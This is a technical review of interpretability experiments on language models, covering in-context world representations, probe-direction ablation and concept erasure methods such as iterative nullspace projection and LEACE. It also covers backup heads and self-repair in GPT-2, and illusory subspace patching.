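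An induction circuit might produce the same gap. When the model continues the walk directly, the current word is at the last position, where induction heads can match it to earlier occurrences. After the formatting tokens, the model first has to retrieve that word. The experiment shows that a readable layout doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, but the model could be failing because it can't easily copy, rather than because it can't access the layout.

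In the second experiment, adaptive world modelling, the walk is followed by examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two steps below it, and the model must then apply the rule to a new word. Words two steps apart never follow each other in the walk, so recalling consecutive words isn't enough for a two-step rule. All four models did poorly. The best results, on the 4 × 4 grid, were about 40% for both one-step and two-step rules.

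Even 40% may overstate how much the models use the grid. For the one-step rule, choosing at random among the words that appeared next to the query word would score 33%. Lepori and colleagues do not give a baseline for the two-step rule, but guessing by elimination would also score 33%. Only eight pairs on a 4 × 4 grid fit that rule, and the prompt shows six of them. Those six pairs and the query word use 13 of the 16 words, so the answer is one of the remaining three.

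Several controls narrow down the cause of the failure:

- When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models scored over 75% on the 4 × 4 grid. They could therefore infer the rule from examples.
- Longer walks and prompts with solved problems at the start did not help.
- The layout was less clear in the activations for words in the rule examples than for the same words in the walk.

The last result suggests that the models failed to carry the layout forward to where it was needed, not that the layout was there and went unused.

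Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models, which reason in text before answering. These did better on lines, but their accuracy dropped sharply on grids. The two Gemini models were almost perfect when the prompt described the layout explicitly. The researchers could not inspect the models' activations, so these scores provide little evidence about whether the models formed internal layouts that they didn't use. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

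The study did not edit activations in any model. Its conclusion that the layouts are largely inert is based on the gap between what the researchers could read and what the models got right. But a model could use a layout and still fail, for instance because the layout is too imprecise.

### An order stated outright

David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, reach a more positive conclusion. They state a new order for the weekdays in the prompt instead of giving a walk, specify that the normal order does not apply, and ask which day comes a given number of steps after another. In the largest Gemma 4 model (31 billion parameters), the average activations at the end of the prompt follow the new order. Distances between these averages have a rank correlation of 0.87 with distances in the new order and -0.03 with distances in the normal order.

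To test for a causal effect, David and Fomin replaced the activation at the day in the question with the activation for another day from the same prompt. They tried all 42 ordered pairs of different days under two scrambled orders. At the best layers, the model always answered with the day after the substituted one in the stated order. When the prompt gave the normal calendar instead, the same substitution always produced the calendar day after the substituted one. In each case, answers matched the other order about as often as chance (14%).

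Two controls support this result. A random vector of the same length changed the answer only at the chance rate. Writing the substitute's activation at the wrong position, one token away from the day, worked in the earliest layers but not by about 45% of the way through the network. Below 12 billion parameters, no model passed this position control at a deep layer where the patch also worked reliably:

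| Model | Follows stated order | Follows calendar when stated | Passes position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma E2B | 90% | 0% | No |
| Gemma E4B | 89% | 48% | No |
| Gemma 12B | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Gemma 31B | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Qwen 4B | 73% | 100% | No |
| Qwen 9B | 89% | 100% | No |
| Qwen 27B | 100% | 100% | Yes |

The percentages come from each model's strongest layer for that test. David and Fomin acknowledge that the patch shows where the effect occurs but not which geometric direction carries it. The patch replaces the whole activation at the day's token, including everything that identifies the day.

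The patch is also questionable evidence for the new layout because it is applied at the day's token, where the activations still follow the calendar. They follow the stated order only towards the end of the prompt. The patch therefore changes which day the model is asked about, and the model could then find that day in the prompt's list and read off the next one. David and Fomin rule out a fixed calendar lookup, because the same patch gives different answers under different orders, but looking up the order in the prompt would give the same results.

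The model's ordinary answers also seem to come from lookup more than from movement around a ring. Gemma 31B was always right about one step but averaged 57% over one to six steps when it had to answer immediately. When the prompt told it to work through the steps one at a time, it scored 100%. As in the study by Lepori and colleagues, a clear layout did not mean that the model could answer questions about more distant positions.

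### Causal for one behaviour and unused in another

"Causal" and "epiphenomenal" therefore describe a structure's relation to a particular behaviour. Changing a word's coordinates on the grid can change the next step of the walk, even if the same layout has no effect when the model has to apply a two-step rule. An experiment on a single task cannot show that a layout is epiphenomenal without qualification, because that would require showing that the layout affects nothing the model does.

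A model might use the layout to predict the next step when the walk is in the user's message but not when it is in the model's reply, or vice versa. Both count as next-step prediction, so a claim that the model uses or doesn't use the layout should name the inputs as well as the behaviour.

To show that a model does not use a layout, researchers first need evidence that it could do the task if it had the information. Otherwise, the model might fail because it cannot apply the rule. Lepori and colleagues gave models explicit coordinates, which provides this evidence for the models that then did well, but not for those that still performed poorly.

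They also need an intervention strong enough to reveal an effect if there is one, since a redundant copy of the layout could mask it. One way to check is to test the same ablation on a behaviour that does depend on the layout. If the ablation disrupts the next step of the walk but leaves answers to the two-step rule unchanged, the unchanged answers are much stronger evidence that the rule doesn't depend on the layout. If the model is already guessing on the two-step task, its accuracy can't fall much, so it would be more informative to insert a different layout by interchange and measure the logits.

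*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. The researchers added up to 32 worked demonstrations to the two-step task, each with its own walk and a new assignment of words to positions. Accuracy rose in all three Qwen3 models they studied in detail, on all five kinds of grid, while the layout for the final question remained about equally readable. Some of the gain could come from the models learning to rule out words already used, a possibility the researchers also discuss.

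To test whether the layout contributed, the researchers trained a probe to read which words were neighbours, removed the directions it used, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this 20 times. They did this at every layer, for the words in the final walk. Repeating the removal makes it less likely that a remaining copy of the layout will hide an effect. The damage from removing the layout, relative to removing random subspaces, was greater when the prompt included demonstrations than when it did not.

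The prompt can therefore change how much the same model depends on a layout, even when the layout is equally readable. The evidence that demonstrations make models use the layout more is stronger than the evidence that models don't use it at all without demonstrations, because accuracy without demonstrations is lower and has less room to fall. The random control also doesn't rule out that the repeated removals deleted other information the task needs.

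## Deleting a probe direction in state-tracking models

Matsutani and colleagues removed the grid layout 20 times because a single removal can leave a copy behind. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang shows that this problem affects a very common kind of ablation, in which the experimenter trains a probe, deletes the direction it uses, and treats the loss of accuracy as a measure of how much the model needs the variable.

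Jiang tested this on three tasks in which a network has to keep track of a changing state:

- Parity: after each bit, output whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.
- Permutation composition: each input symbol rearranges three objects, and the network outputs the arrangement so far, one of six.
- Bracket depth: output how many brackets are open at each point, from 0 to 10.

The networks were small, with four layers and mostly 128 numbers per activation. They included transformers and models that carry a state from one token to the next, namely two kinds of recurrent network (LSTM and GRU) and two versions of Mamba, a newer architecture. Jiang also fine-tuned pretrained Pythia and Mamba models on the same tasks.

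### Why deleting one direction is not a necessity test

Suppose $y$ is 1 for odd parity and −1 for even, and the network stores it twice:

$$h = (y,\; y)$$

A probe that reads the first coordinate is always right. Deleting that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe that reads the second coordinate is also always right.

The effect on the model's answer depends on how the later layers read the activation. If they read only the first coordinate, the answer is lost. If they read only the second, the answer doesn't change. If they add the two, the total falls from $2y$ to $y$, which has the same sign, so the answer is still correct. The activation contains $y$ in all three cases, so neither a large drop in accuracy nor the absence of one shows whether the model needs the variable.

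Jiang's remedy is to train a new probe on the ablated activations. If it does as well as the old one, the ablation did not remove the variable. The new probe did as well in every combination of model and task. In one comparison, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion, and in another it went from 0.987 to 0.988. New probes could still read the variable even after every direction the original probe used was deleted (one direction for a two-class probe, five for six classes, and ten for 11).

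In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) makes the inference that Jiang criticises. Singh trained a one-layer transformer on interleaved strings of brackets and deleted the main direction of a probe for bracket depth. The proportion of strings with no errors fell to almost zero, while deleting random directions had no effect. Singh concludes that the depth representation is necessary and that no other encoding makes up for its loss.

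The experiment shows that the output layer relied on this direction. But the study reports no refitted probe, so other directions may still have contained the depth. The edited activations also went straight to the output layer, so the rest of the network could not use another copy. The near-total collapse is partly due to the measure, since one mistake makes a whole string count as wrong. A model that got each position right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would complete only about 8% of 50-symbol strings without a mistake.

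An ablation can also miss its target because the probe and the ablation act on different versions of the activations. Researchers often divide each activation coordinate by its standard deviation before training a probe. The probe's weights then describe a direction in the rescaled space, and the experimenter has to divide them by the same standard deviations to find the direction to delete. Jiang's earlier analysis had a related problem at the last layer, where the probe read activations after the final normalisation step but the ablation changed them before it. In that analysis, deleting the probe direction seemed to do little harm at any layer of the pretrained Mamba. When the probe and ablation were applied at the same point, one layer showed a loss of 46%.

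### Repeating the deletion until a probe fails

Iterative nullspace projection is a way to remove everything that a linear probe can read:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the variable from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the probe's nullspace, the set of directions to which the probe does not respond.
3. Train a new probe on the projected activations.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than chance, or until the number of deleted directions reaches a limit.
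5. Run the model with all of these directions deleted, and compare the loss with that from deleting the same number of random directions.

In the $(y, y)$ example, the first round might delete the first coordinate and the second round the other, after which no probe can recover $y$.

Jiang reports the damage as a relative loss, which is 0 if accuracy does not change and 1 if it falls to chance. For parity, where chance is 50%, a fall from 100% to 60% is a relative loss of 0.8. The five small architectures and two tasks, parity and permutation composition, give ten combinations. In nine of them, erasing the readable subspace caused a relative loss of 0.78 to 0.98, while erasing random subspaces of the same size never caused more than 0.039.

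In the pretrained models, deleting many directions reversed some conclusions from single-direction ablation. A probe read parity from the last layer of Mamba-130M with 97.9% accuracy, but deleting its direction there reduced the model's accuracy by only 0.02% (relative). Deleting about 255 directions near the end of the network caused a relative loss of 89%, compared with 1.3% for random directions. A new probe still scored 0.635 afterward, so the erasure was incomplete.

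Mamba on parity was the one exception among the ten small-network combinations. The average loss was 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.40 across four training runs. In at least one run, Jiang could erase the parity subspace without any loss, even though a probe could read parity from it almost perfectly. Thorough erasure can therefore show that a model does not depend on a readable subspace, and success in nine combinations does not remove the need to test the tenth. Jiang does not attribute the exception to the Mamba architecture, since results for parity in the pretrained Pythia varied almost as much between runs.

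The nine large losses may be less informative than they look. On both tasks, the variable is also the answer, and it is most readable in the last layer. In the pretrained Mamba, only a normalisation step and the output head follow that layer. If the small networks end in the same way and the head is linear, erasing the variable there so that no linear classifier could read it would almost have to destroy the answer, because the head is itself a linear classifier. The exception would then be more surprising than the losses, since a model that still answers correctly must be using parity information that the refitted probes missed.

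Bracket depth provides a test at earlier layers, but the control is much weaker there. Erasing depth from the small transformer caused a relative loss of 0.93, and deleting a random subspace of the same size still caused a loss of 0.59, because a subspace that size took up most of the layer.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced the method in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), where they applied it to BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They erased grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. In the version below, the input also included the word BERT had to predict.

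| Erased property | Directions deleted | Accuracy after erasure | After random deletion | After erasure, with the property given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |

The model's accuracy before erasure was about 94%. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but erasing this property did no harm. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure.

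The last column shows the results of a control for deleting too much information. Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct value of the erased property and retrained the part that produces the answer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage. Accuracy recovered for part of speech but not for grammatical relations, where the erasure had deleted 738 of BERT's 768 directions and must have removed other useful information. The control somewhat overstates recovery, because retraining with the extra information also improved the intact model by three to four points.

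### Erasing a variable in one step

A later method, least-squares concept erasure, deletes far less. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same average activation. The experimenter therefore only has to remove the differences between the class averages. For a variable with two values, the method's formula simplifies to

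$$h' = h - \big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big)\, m$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $m$ points from one class average towards the other, and $w$ is the best least-squares probe, scaled so that $w \cdot m = 1$. The method reads the variable along one direction and subtracts it along another.

To see why this helps, add some unrelated variation $n$ to one of the two copies:

$$h = (y + n,\; y)$$

The best probe reads the second coordinate, since that copy is exact. Deleting its direction leaves $(y + n, 0)$, from which a new probe can still read $y$ if $n$ is small. The class averages are $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, so $m = (1, 1)$, and the formula instead subtracts $y$ from both coordinates. This leaves $(n, 0)$, which removes both copies of $y$ and keeps $n$ intact. Iterative nullspace projection would take two rounds and end at $(0, 0)$, which also destroys $n$. If $n$ were another variable that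 the model needed, the experimenter would wrongly blame the damage on the loss of $y$.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that if the activations are first rescaled to have equal variance in all directions, removing a two-valued variable in this way never requires deleting more than one direction. Iterative projection deleted an average of 140 directions for parity in Pythia-160M, so these cannot all have been separate copies of parity that had to be deleted one by one. Some of the 0.71 relative loss in that model could therefore come from deleting other information in those directions. The comparison with random subspaces does not rule this out.

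The choice of eraser had large effects in two experiments in *LEACE*. The first repeated the part-of-speech test on BERT. Iterative projection deleted 360 directions and still left a probe above chance, whereas the one-step method deleted 17. Switching to the one-step method also moved the layer where erasure did the most damage from layer 6 to layer 11. The second experiment erased part of speech at every layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with the one-step method, and to 3.24 with an older method that ignores correlations between features. Both methods remove what a linear classifier can read, so the extra damage came from how the older method removed it.

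*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also describes a newer method, SPLINCE, which erases a variable while preserving the activation's covariance with the task label. The method could reduce the damage to other information in some studies, but it cannot help with Jiang's tasks, because the variable to erase in those tasks is the task label.

### The most readable layer and the most damaging one

Researchers often choose where to intervene by finding the layer where a probe is most accurate. For bracket depth in the pretrained models, Jiang found that deleting the probe's direction did more harm at an earlier layer:

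| Model | Most readable layer | Relative loss there | Most damaging layer | Relative loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

Layers are numbered from 0, and the losses are averages over four fine-tuning runs. An experimenter who tested only the layer of Mamba-130M where bracket depth is most readable would have concluded that the model hardly uses it.

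However, these figures come from deleting a single direction, which by Jiang's own argument does not erase the variable. They show where one direction is hard to replace, which may not be where the model depends most on bracket depth. In Mamba, depth may be spread over more directions in the last layer. The results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points for the 21.2% loss in Pythia-410M. The gap did not appear for parity or permutation composition in Pythia-160M, where the variable was most readable in the last layer and deleting the direction there did the most damage.

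The most readable layer can be hard to identify. In the small networks, probes for bracket depth often scored exactly 1.000 at several consecutive layers, so small differences between runs determined which layer was selected. For the small Mamba, two runs selected layer 2, where deletion caused a relative loss of 0.12 to 0.14, and two selected layer 3, where it caused none. Averaging these results made the model look inconsistent because the runs had tested different layers. Jiang therefore tests every layer and, when a single choice is necessary, takes the earliest layer whose probe scores within half a percentage point of the best.

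### What linear erasure leaves behind

All of these methods remove only what a linear probe can find. Suppose a network stores $y$ as $(a, ay)$, where $a$ is 1 or −1 at random. Both coordinates average zero whether $y$ is 1 or −1, so a linear probe performs at chance and the one-step method removes nothing. But the product of the coordinates is $a^2 y = y$, which later layers can learn to approximate.

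Jiang also trained small neural networks as probes. At the most readable layers of the small transformers and Mambas, these probes were at most 0.75 percentage points more accurate than linear probes on parity and bracket depth. This suggests that linear probes missed little in the intact activations. But a nonlinear probe might still recover a variable after a linear erasure, because the activations can encode it both linearly and nonlinearly.

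Even a linear readout can sometimes separate classes whose averages are equal. For example, even sequences might always score 0 along some direction, while odd ones score 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both classes average 0, so a probe trained in the usual way learns nothing from this direction. Yet a cutoff at 0.5 would classify 95% of a balanced set correctly.

Later layers can also make an erased variable readable again. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the layers after it were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. An erasure can therefore pass the refit check at one layer and still leave enough information for later layers to recover the variable. Later components may also compensate for the ablation. *LEACE* offers no general way to remove nonlinear information, and conjectures that no practical method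 can do so without damaging the rest of the activation unless the experimenter knows in detail how the data arose.

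## Attention heads for which removal and transplanting disagree

The best-documented cases in which later components compensate for an ablation involve attention heads. Heads write into the subspaces that manifold claims are about, such as those of the number helices in GPT-J, so later components can also compensate when one of these subspaces is ablated. The opposite problem also occurs with heads. A head may be necessary for a task and its activation may contain readable information about that task, yet moving the activation to another prompt may not change the answer as expected.

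### A circuit for copying the right name

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is an example of indirect object identification. The model has to name the person who receives the object, which it can do by finding the name that occurs only once. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small uses 26 attention heads and has three main steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and write its earlier position into the residual stream.
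2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") move this information to the last token, where it makes later heads attend less to "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output, using path patching to replace each head's direct contribution to the logits. The logit difference fell sharply when they did this for head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (the layer, then the head, both counted from zero). On average, these heads put 59% of their attention on the right name. They also copy names in general. When the researchers passed name tokens through the heads' weights, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to the right name but lower its logit.

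### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with their averages over sentences containing unrelated names, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. The drop should have been much larger if these heads produce the answer.

They then repeated the path patching experiment on the damaged model and found other heads writing the right name to the output. They selected the eight with the largest direct effect and called them backup name movers. In the undamaged model, four of these heads already behaved much like name movers, while the other four attended to both names equally or mainly to the subject. Of the two heads that had lowered the right name's logit in the undamaged model, one now lowered it less and the other, 10.7, raised it.

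Path patching shows that the name movers are the main direct source of the answer on ordinary inputs, although ablation alone would have suggested that they barely matter.

### Direct and total effects

The two experiments disagree because they measure different quantities, which *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines formally. A head's direct effect is the change in the output when the head's value changes and every other component keeps its original value. Its total effect is the change in the output when later components recompute in response. Path patching from a head to the logits measures the direct effect, and ablation measures the total effect.

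Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give numbers for the name movers. On their prompts, removing the three heads reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, a total effect of 0.28. Meanwhile, the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. If nothing else had changed, the name movers' own direct contribution must have been

$$0.28 + (1.68 - 0.57) = 1.39$$

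which is about five times their total effect. The true figure is probably higher, because the heads that normally lower the right name's logit would also have offset some of the loss.

A larger direct contribution doesn't prove that the backup heads preserved the answer, so Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the backup heads at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by 0.57 more than when the backups were free to respond, so their response does matter. But that is only about half of the 1.11 rise in their direct contribution, which suggests that other components compensated when the backups could not.

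The list of eight backups may also be incomplete. Gong and colleagues ranked all the other heads by how much more damage their ablation did once the name movers were gone. Holding the top eight heads in this ranking at their original outputs caused a drop of 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads. The ranking placed a documented backup above another head 94% of the time. This figure fell to 40% when the researchers instead removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

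A researcher who ablates a manifold and sees little change could use the same check, but would have to freeze only the suspected backups at their original outputs. A character count in an early layer affects the newline prediction through later heads, so freezing every later component would block this normal route as well as any backup.

### How much later layers restore

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for this behaviour.

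One experiment used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays. It replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of the recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit and now lowered it less.

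Replacing a whole layer is a large intervention, but Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found compensation after ablating single heads in several model families, on text like that used in training. They measured it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. A researcher therefore can't correct an ablation result by assuming that the network always restores a fixed share.

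Some self-repair happens without any later head or MLP changing its output. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the division leaves everything else larger. If the factor changes from $S$ to $S'$ and nothing else responds,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

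Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S$ is 2% larger than $S'$. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. They advise against zero ablation partly because it changes the stream's length the most.

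Rescaling does not explain most of the backup heads' behavior in GPT-2, though. When Gong and colleagues kept the scaling factors at their original values, the effect of ablating the backup heads still grew about 80% as much.

### Backups and counterweights

Removing a head can also have a small total effect because a later component was already cancelling part of the head's output. Rushing and Nanda give the example of an early component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later one that reads this signal and subtracts $0.7x$. Removing the early component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. This counts as 70% repair by the definition above, even though nothing has taken over the early component's role.

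Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They asked four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the model's preference for the right answer. Instead of deleting the neurons' signal, the researchers varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). They then measured how much each later component contributed to the right answer, and fitted a line:

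$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

Lines fitted to the later components' contributions at signal strengths 1, 0 and −1 predicted their contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. A backup that switches on only when the signal disappears should instead respond little at first and then rise. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, which means they contributed more to the right answer as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights.

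This is good evidence that the response is gradual, but it doesn't show that backups and counterweights are as different as their names suggest. A component has a negative slope if it normally opposes the answer and opposes it less when the signal weakens, or if it normally helps a little and helps more when the signal weakens. The eight backup heads in GPT-2, taken together, do the latter. The 81 components may also be atypical, because the researchers chose them for output weights that favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

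In these models, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation the researchers checked. This is consistent with the estimate of around 30% for single heads, because replacing a signal with its opposite doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way deleting it does.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. As the experiment removed ten retrieval heads one at a time, backup heads contributed more and copy-suppression heads lost almost all their effect. A path experiment then removed the retrieval heads' direct contribution only from the inputs of selected later heads, and the backup heads' contribution did not rise. The backup heads' response to a full ablation must therefore depend on more than the loss of this direct input, perhaps on changes in the components between them and the retrieval heads.

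The amount of self-repair can also change with training. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), self-repair of head 9.9 in GPT-2 small grew as the model trained further on indirect object identification. Even the four models that Ahmad and colleagues tested are from 2024 and small by current standards, so it is unclear how much self-repair to expect in the largest models.

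### Heads that a task needs but that do not carry it over

The damage an ablation causes is easy to overinterpret. Quirke (2026) tested this in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, using versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The tasks were arithmetic, comparing numbers, classifying numbers (as odd or even, for example), dates and clock times, with 25 questions each.

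Quirke zero-ablated heads one at a time and, for each task, selected the five whose removal harmed that task most relative to the others. Probes could identify the task from these heads' activations with 76% to 93% accuracy. Two further experiments tested what the heads contribute:

- Restoration: ablate the head at every token, then put its original activation back at some of them, using the same prompt.
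- Transfer: copy the head's activation from a prompt that asks for one operation into a matched prompt that asks for the opposite one.

Removing the five selected heads in Qwen lowered the log probability of the right answer on the clock-time task by 1.875, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest loss on any other task was 0.486, a factor of 1.6. For the most important head, 0.0, restoring its activation over the second half of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it during the answer repaired only 6%. Taken alone, these results would suggest that this head carries the information about whether to add or subtract hours.

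The transfer experiment does not support that conclusion. Copying the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. But in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, copying raised the log probability of the source prompt's answer even more, by 1.338. Answers that were impossible or in the wrong format also became more likely. The activation carried over something about the source prompt, but not specifically the operation.

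In other cases the transfer did almost nothing, or moved the model away from the source prompt's answer:

| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired by restoration in the prompt | Change in log probability of the source's answer after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.0 | 82% | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, classifying numbers | 0.5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 8.11 | 95% | −0.210 |
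| Llama, comparison | 6.4 | 104% | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 102% | +0.001 |

For heads 0.0 and 8.11, the restoration covered only the second half of the prompt. Quirke ran the full set of transfer controls on about eight of the 15 model-task combinations, and no head tested with them clearly carried an operation to the new prompt.

Whether a head looks specific to a task can also depend on the measure. In Qwen, head 23.12 looked specific to arithmetic when measured by log probabilities. Restoring the head during the answer repaired all the damage from ablating it, and restoring it in the prompt repaired 2%. When Quirke counted exact answers instead, the ablation reduced accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on arithmetic, but by as much as 10 on another task.

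### Why restoration is weaker evidence than transfer

Restoring a head at every token where it was ablated would recreate the original run, so it would repair all the damage whatever the head contained. Restoring it only in the prompt is more informative because it shows when the model depends on the head. It still doesn't show what the head contributes, because it restores the whole activation at once.

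For example, suppose a head writes $b + s$ to the residual stream. The vector $b$ is the same for every prompt in the task, and later layers depend on it. The vector $s$ differs between addition and subtraction, but nothing reads it. The four tests would then give these results:

- Zero ablation removes $b$ and harms the answer.
- A probe can read the operation from $s$.
- Restoration brings back $b$ and repairs the damage.
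- Transfer replaces $s$ and leaves $b$ unchanged, so the answer stays the same.

This would produce the pattern in the Llama and Mistral rows where the transfer had almost no effect. Mean ablation over the task's prompts could test the explanation, because it would preserve $b$ and so do no harm if nothing reads $s$. Quirke used zero ablation, so the results do not rule out the explanation. It can't explain the clock-time head in Qwen, where the transfer did change the model's scores.

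### Other explanations for a failed transfer

A failed transfer doesn't prove that the head carries no information about the operation, because the target prompt still specifies the original operation and other heads can read it. This is a particular problem for head 0.0 in Qwen. It is in the first layer, so its only input is the prompt's tokens, and other heads can read "before" or "after" from the same tokens. Changing one head's output may not be enough to override them.

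One of Quirke's controls shows that this concern is realistic. It used a function vector, a direction that makes a model perform a particular task when added to its activations. The vector raised Qwen's success rate on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but the rate stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. A state can therefore set the task without being able to override an explicit instruction.

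However, transplanted head outputs can change a model's answer even when the rest of the prompt supports the original one. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with those from sentences in which the two names had swapped roles. The average logit difference between the right and wrong names went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the wrong name now led by almost as much as the right name had. The four heads had to change together because they perform the same role. Quirke also transferred some groups of five heads without success, but chose those heads for the damage their removal caused. The groups may therefore not include all the heads that carry the operation, and MLPs may carry some of it too.

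The operation may also have no single location from which an experimenter could copy it. Quirke trained a small transformer three times to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit, and it learned the task perfectly each time. In one run, exchanging the residual stream at the token that specifies the operation changed which operation the network performed 97% of the time. The other two runs did not develop a strong state of this kind at that token.

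The transfer results for attention heads are point estimates from only 25 questions per task, without confidence intervals. They are therefore stronger evidence against a large effect of these heads on the choice of operation than against a small one.

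## Name-position subspaces and dormant pathways in GPT-2

The heads that Quirke tested failed to transfer an operation even though the tasks needed those heads. A transfer can also succeed in a subspace that the network doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda explain how this happens in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, first in a network with three hidden numbers and then in GPT-2. This matters for manifold claims because researchers often find a subspace by training it to make an exchange succeed, as in distributed alignment search (DAS).

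### An exchange through an unused route

The small network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden numbers and adds them up with fixed weights:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The network's output always equals its input $x$, which reaches the output through $h_3$. The network also copies $x$ into $h_1$, but $h_1$ is disconnected, meaning the output does not depend on it. $h_2$ is dormant, meaning it is zero on every input but would change the output if it were nonzero.

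Suppose an experimenter exchanges the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, an equal mix of $h_1$ and $h_2$, between a base input $x$ and a source input $x'$. The coordinate along $v$ is $x/\sqrt{2}$ for the base and $x'/\sqrt{2}$ for the source, so the hidden state becomes

$$h' = (x, 0, x) + \frac{x' - x}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = \left(\frac{x + x'}{2},\; \frac{x' - x}{2},\; x\right)$$

and the output is

$$y = 2\cdot\frac{x' - x}{2} + x = x'$$

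With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden state after the exchange is $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is 5. The output matches the source input for every pair of inputs, even though $h_3$ still holds the base value.

A direction passes this test only if its coordinate differs between the two inputs and changing that coordinate affects the output. Here the difference comes from $h_1$ and the effect comes from $h_2$. The exchange adds half of the difference in $h_1$ to $h_2$, which produces an off-distribution state because $h_2$ is always zero on ordinary inputs.

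Ablation gives the same misleading answer. Setting the coordinate along $v$ to zero leaves

$$h' = \left(\frac{x}{2},\; -\frac{x}{2},\; x\right), \qquad y = -x + x = 0$$

The output no longer depends on the input at all. By both tests, the network relies on $v$.

Exchanging the three numbers separately shows the problem. Exchanging $h_1$ has no effect, exchanging $h_2$ replaces a zero with a zero, and exchanging $h_3$ changes the output to $x'$. Exchanging $h_1$ and $h_2$ together also has no effect, even though the plane they span contains $v$.

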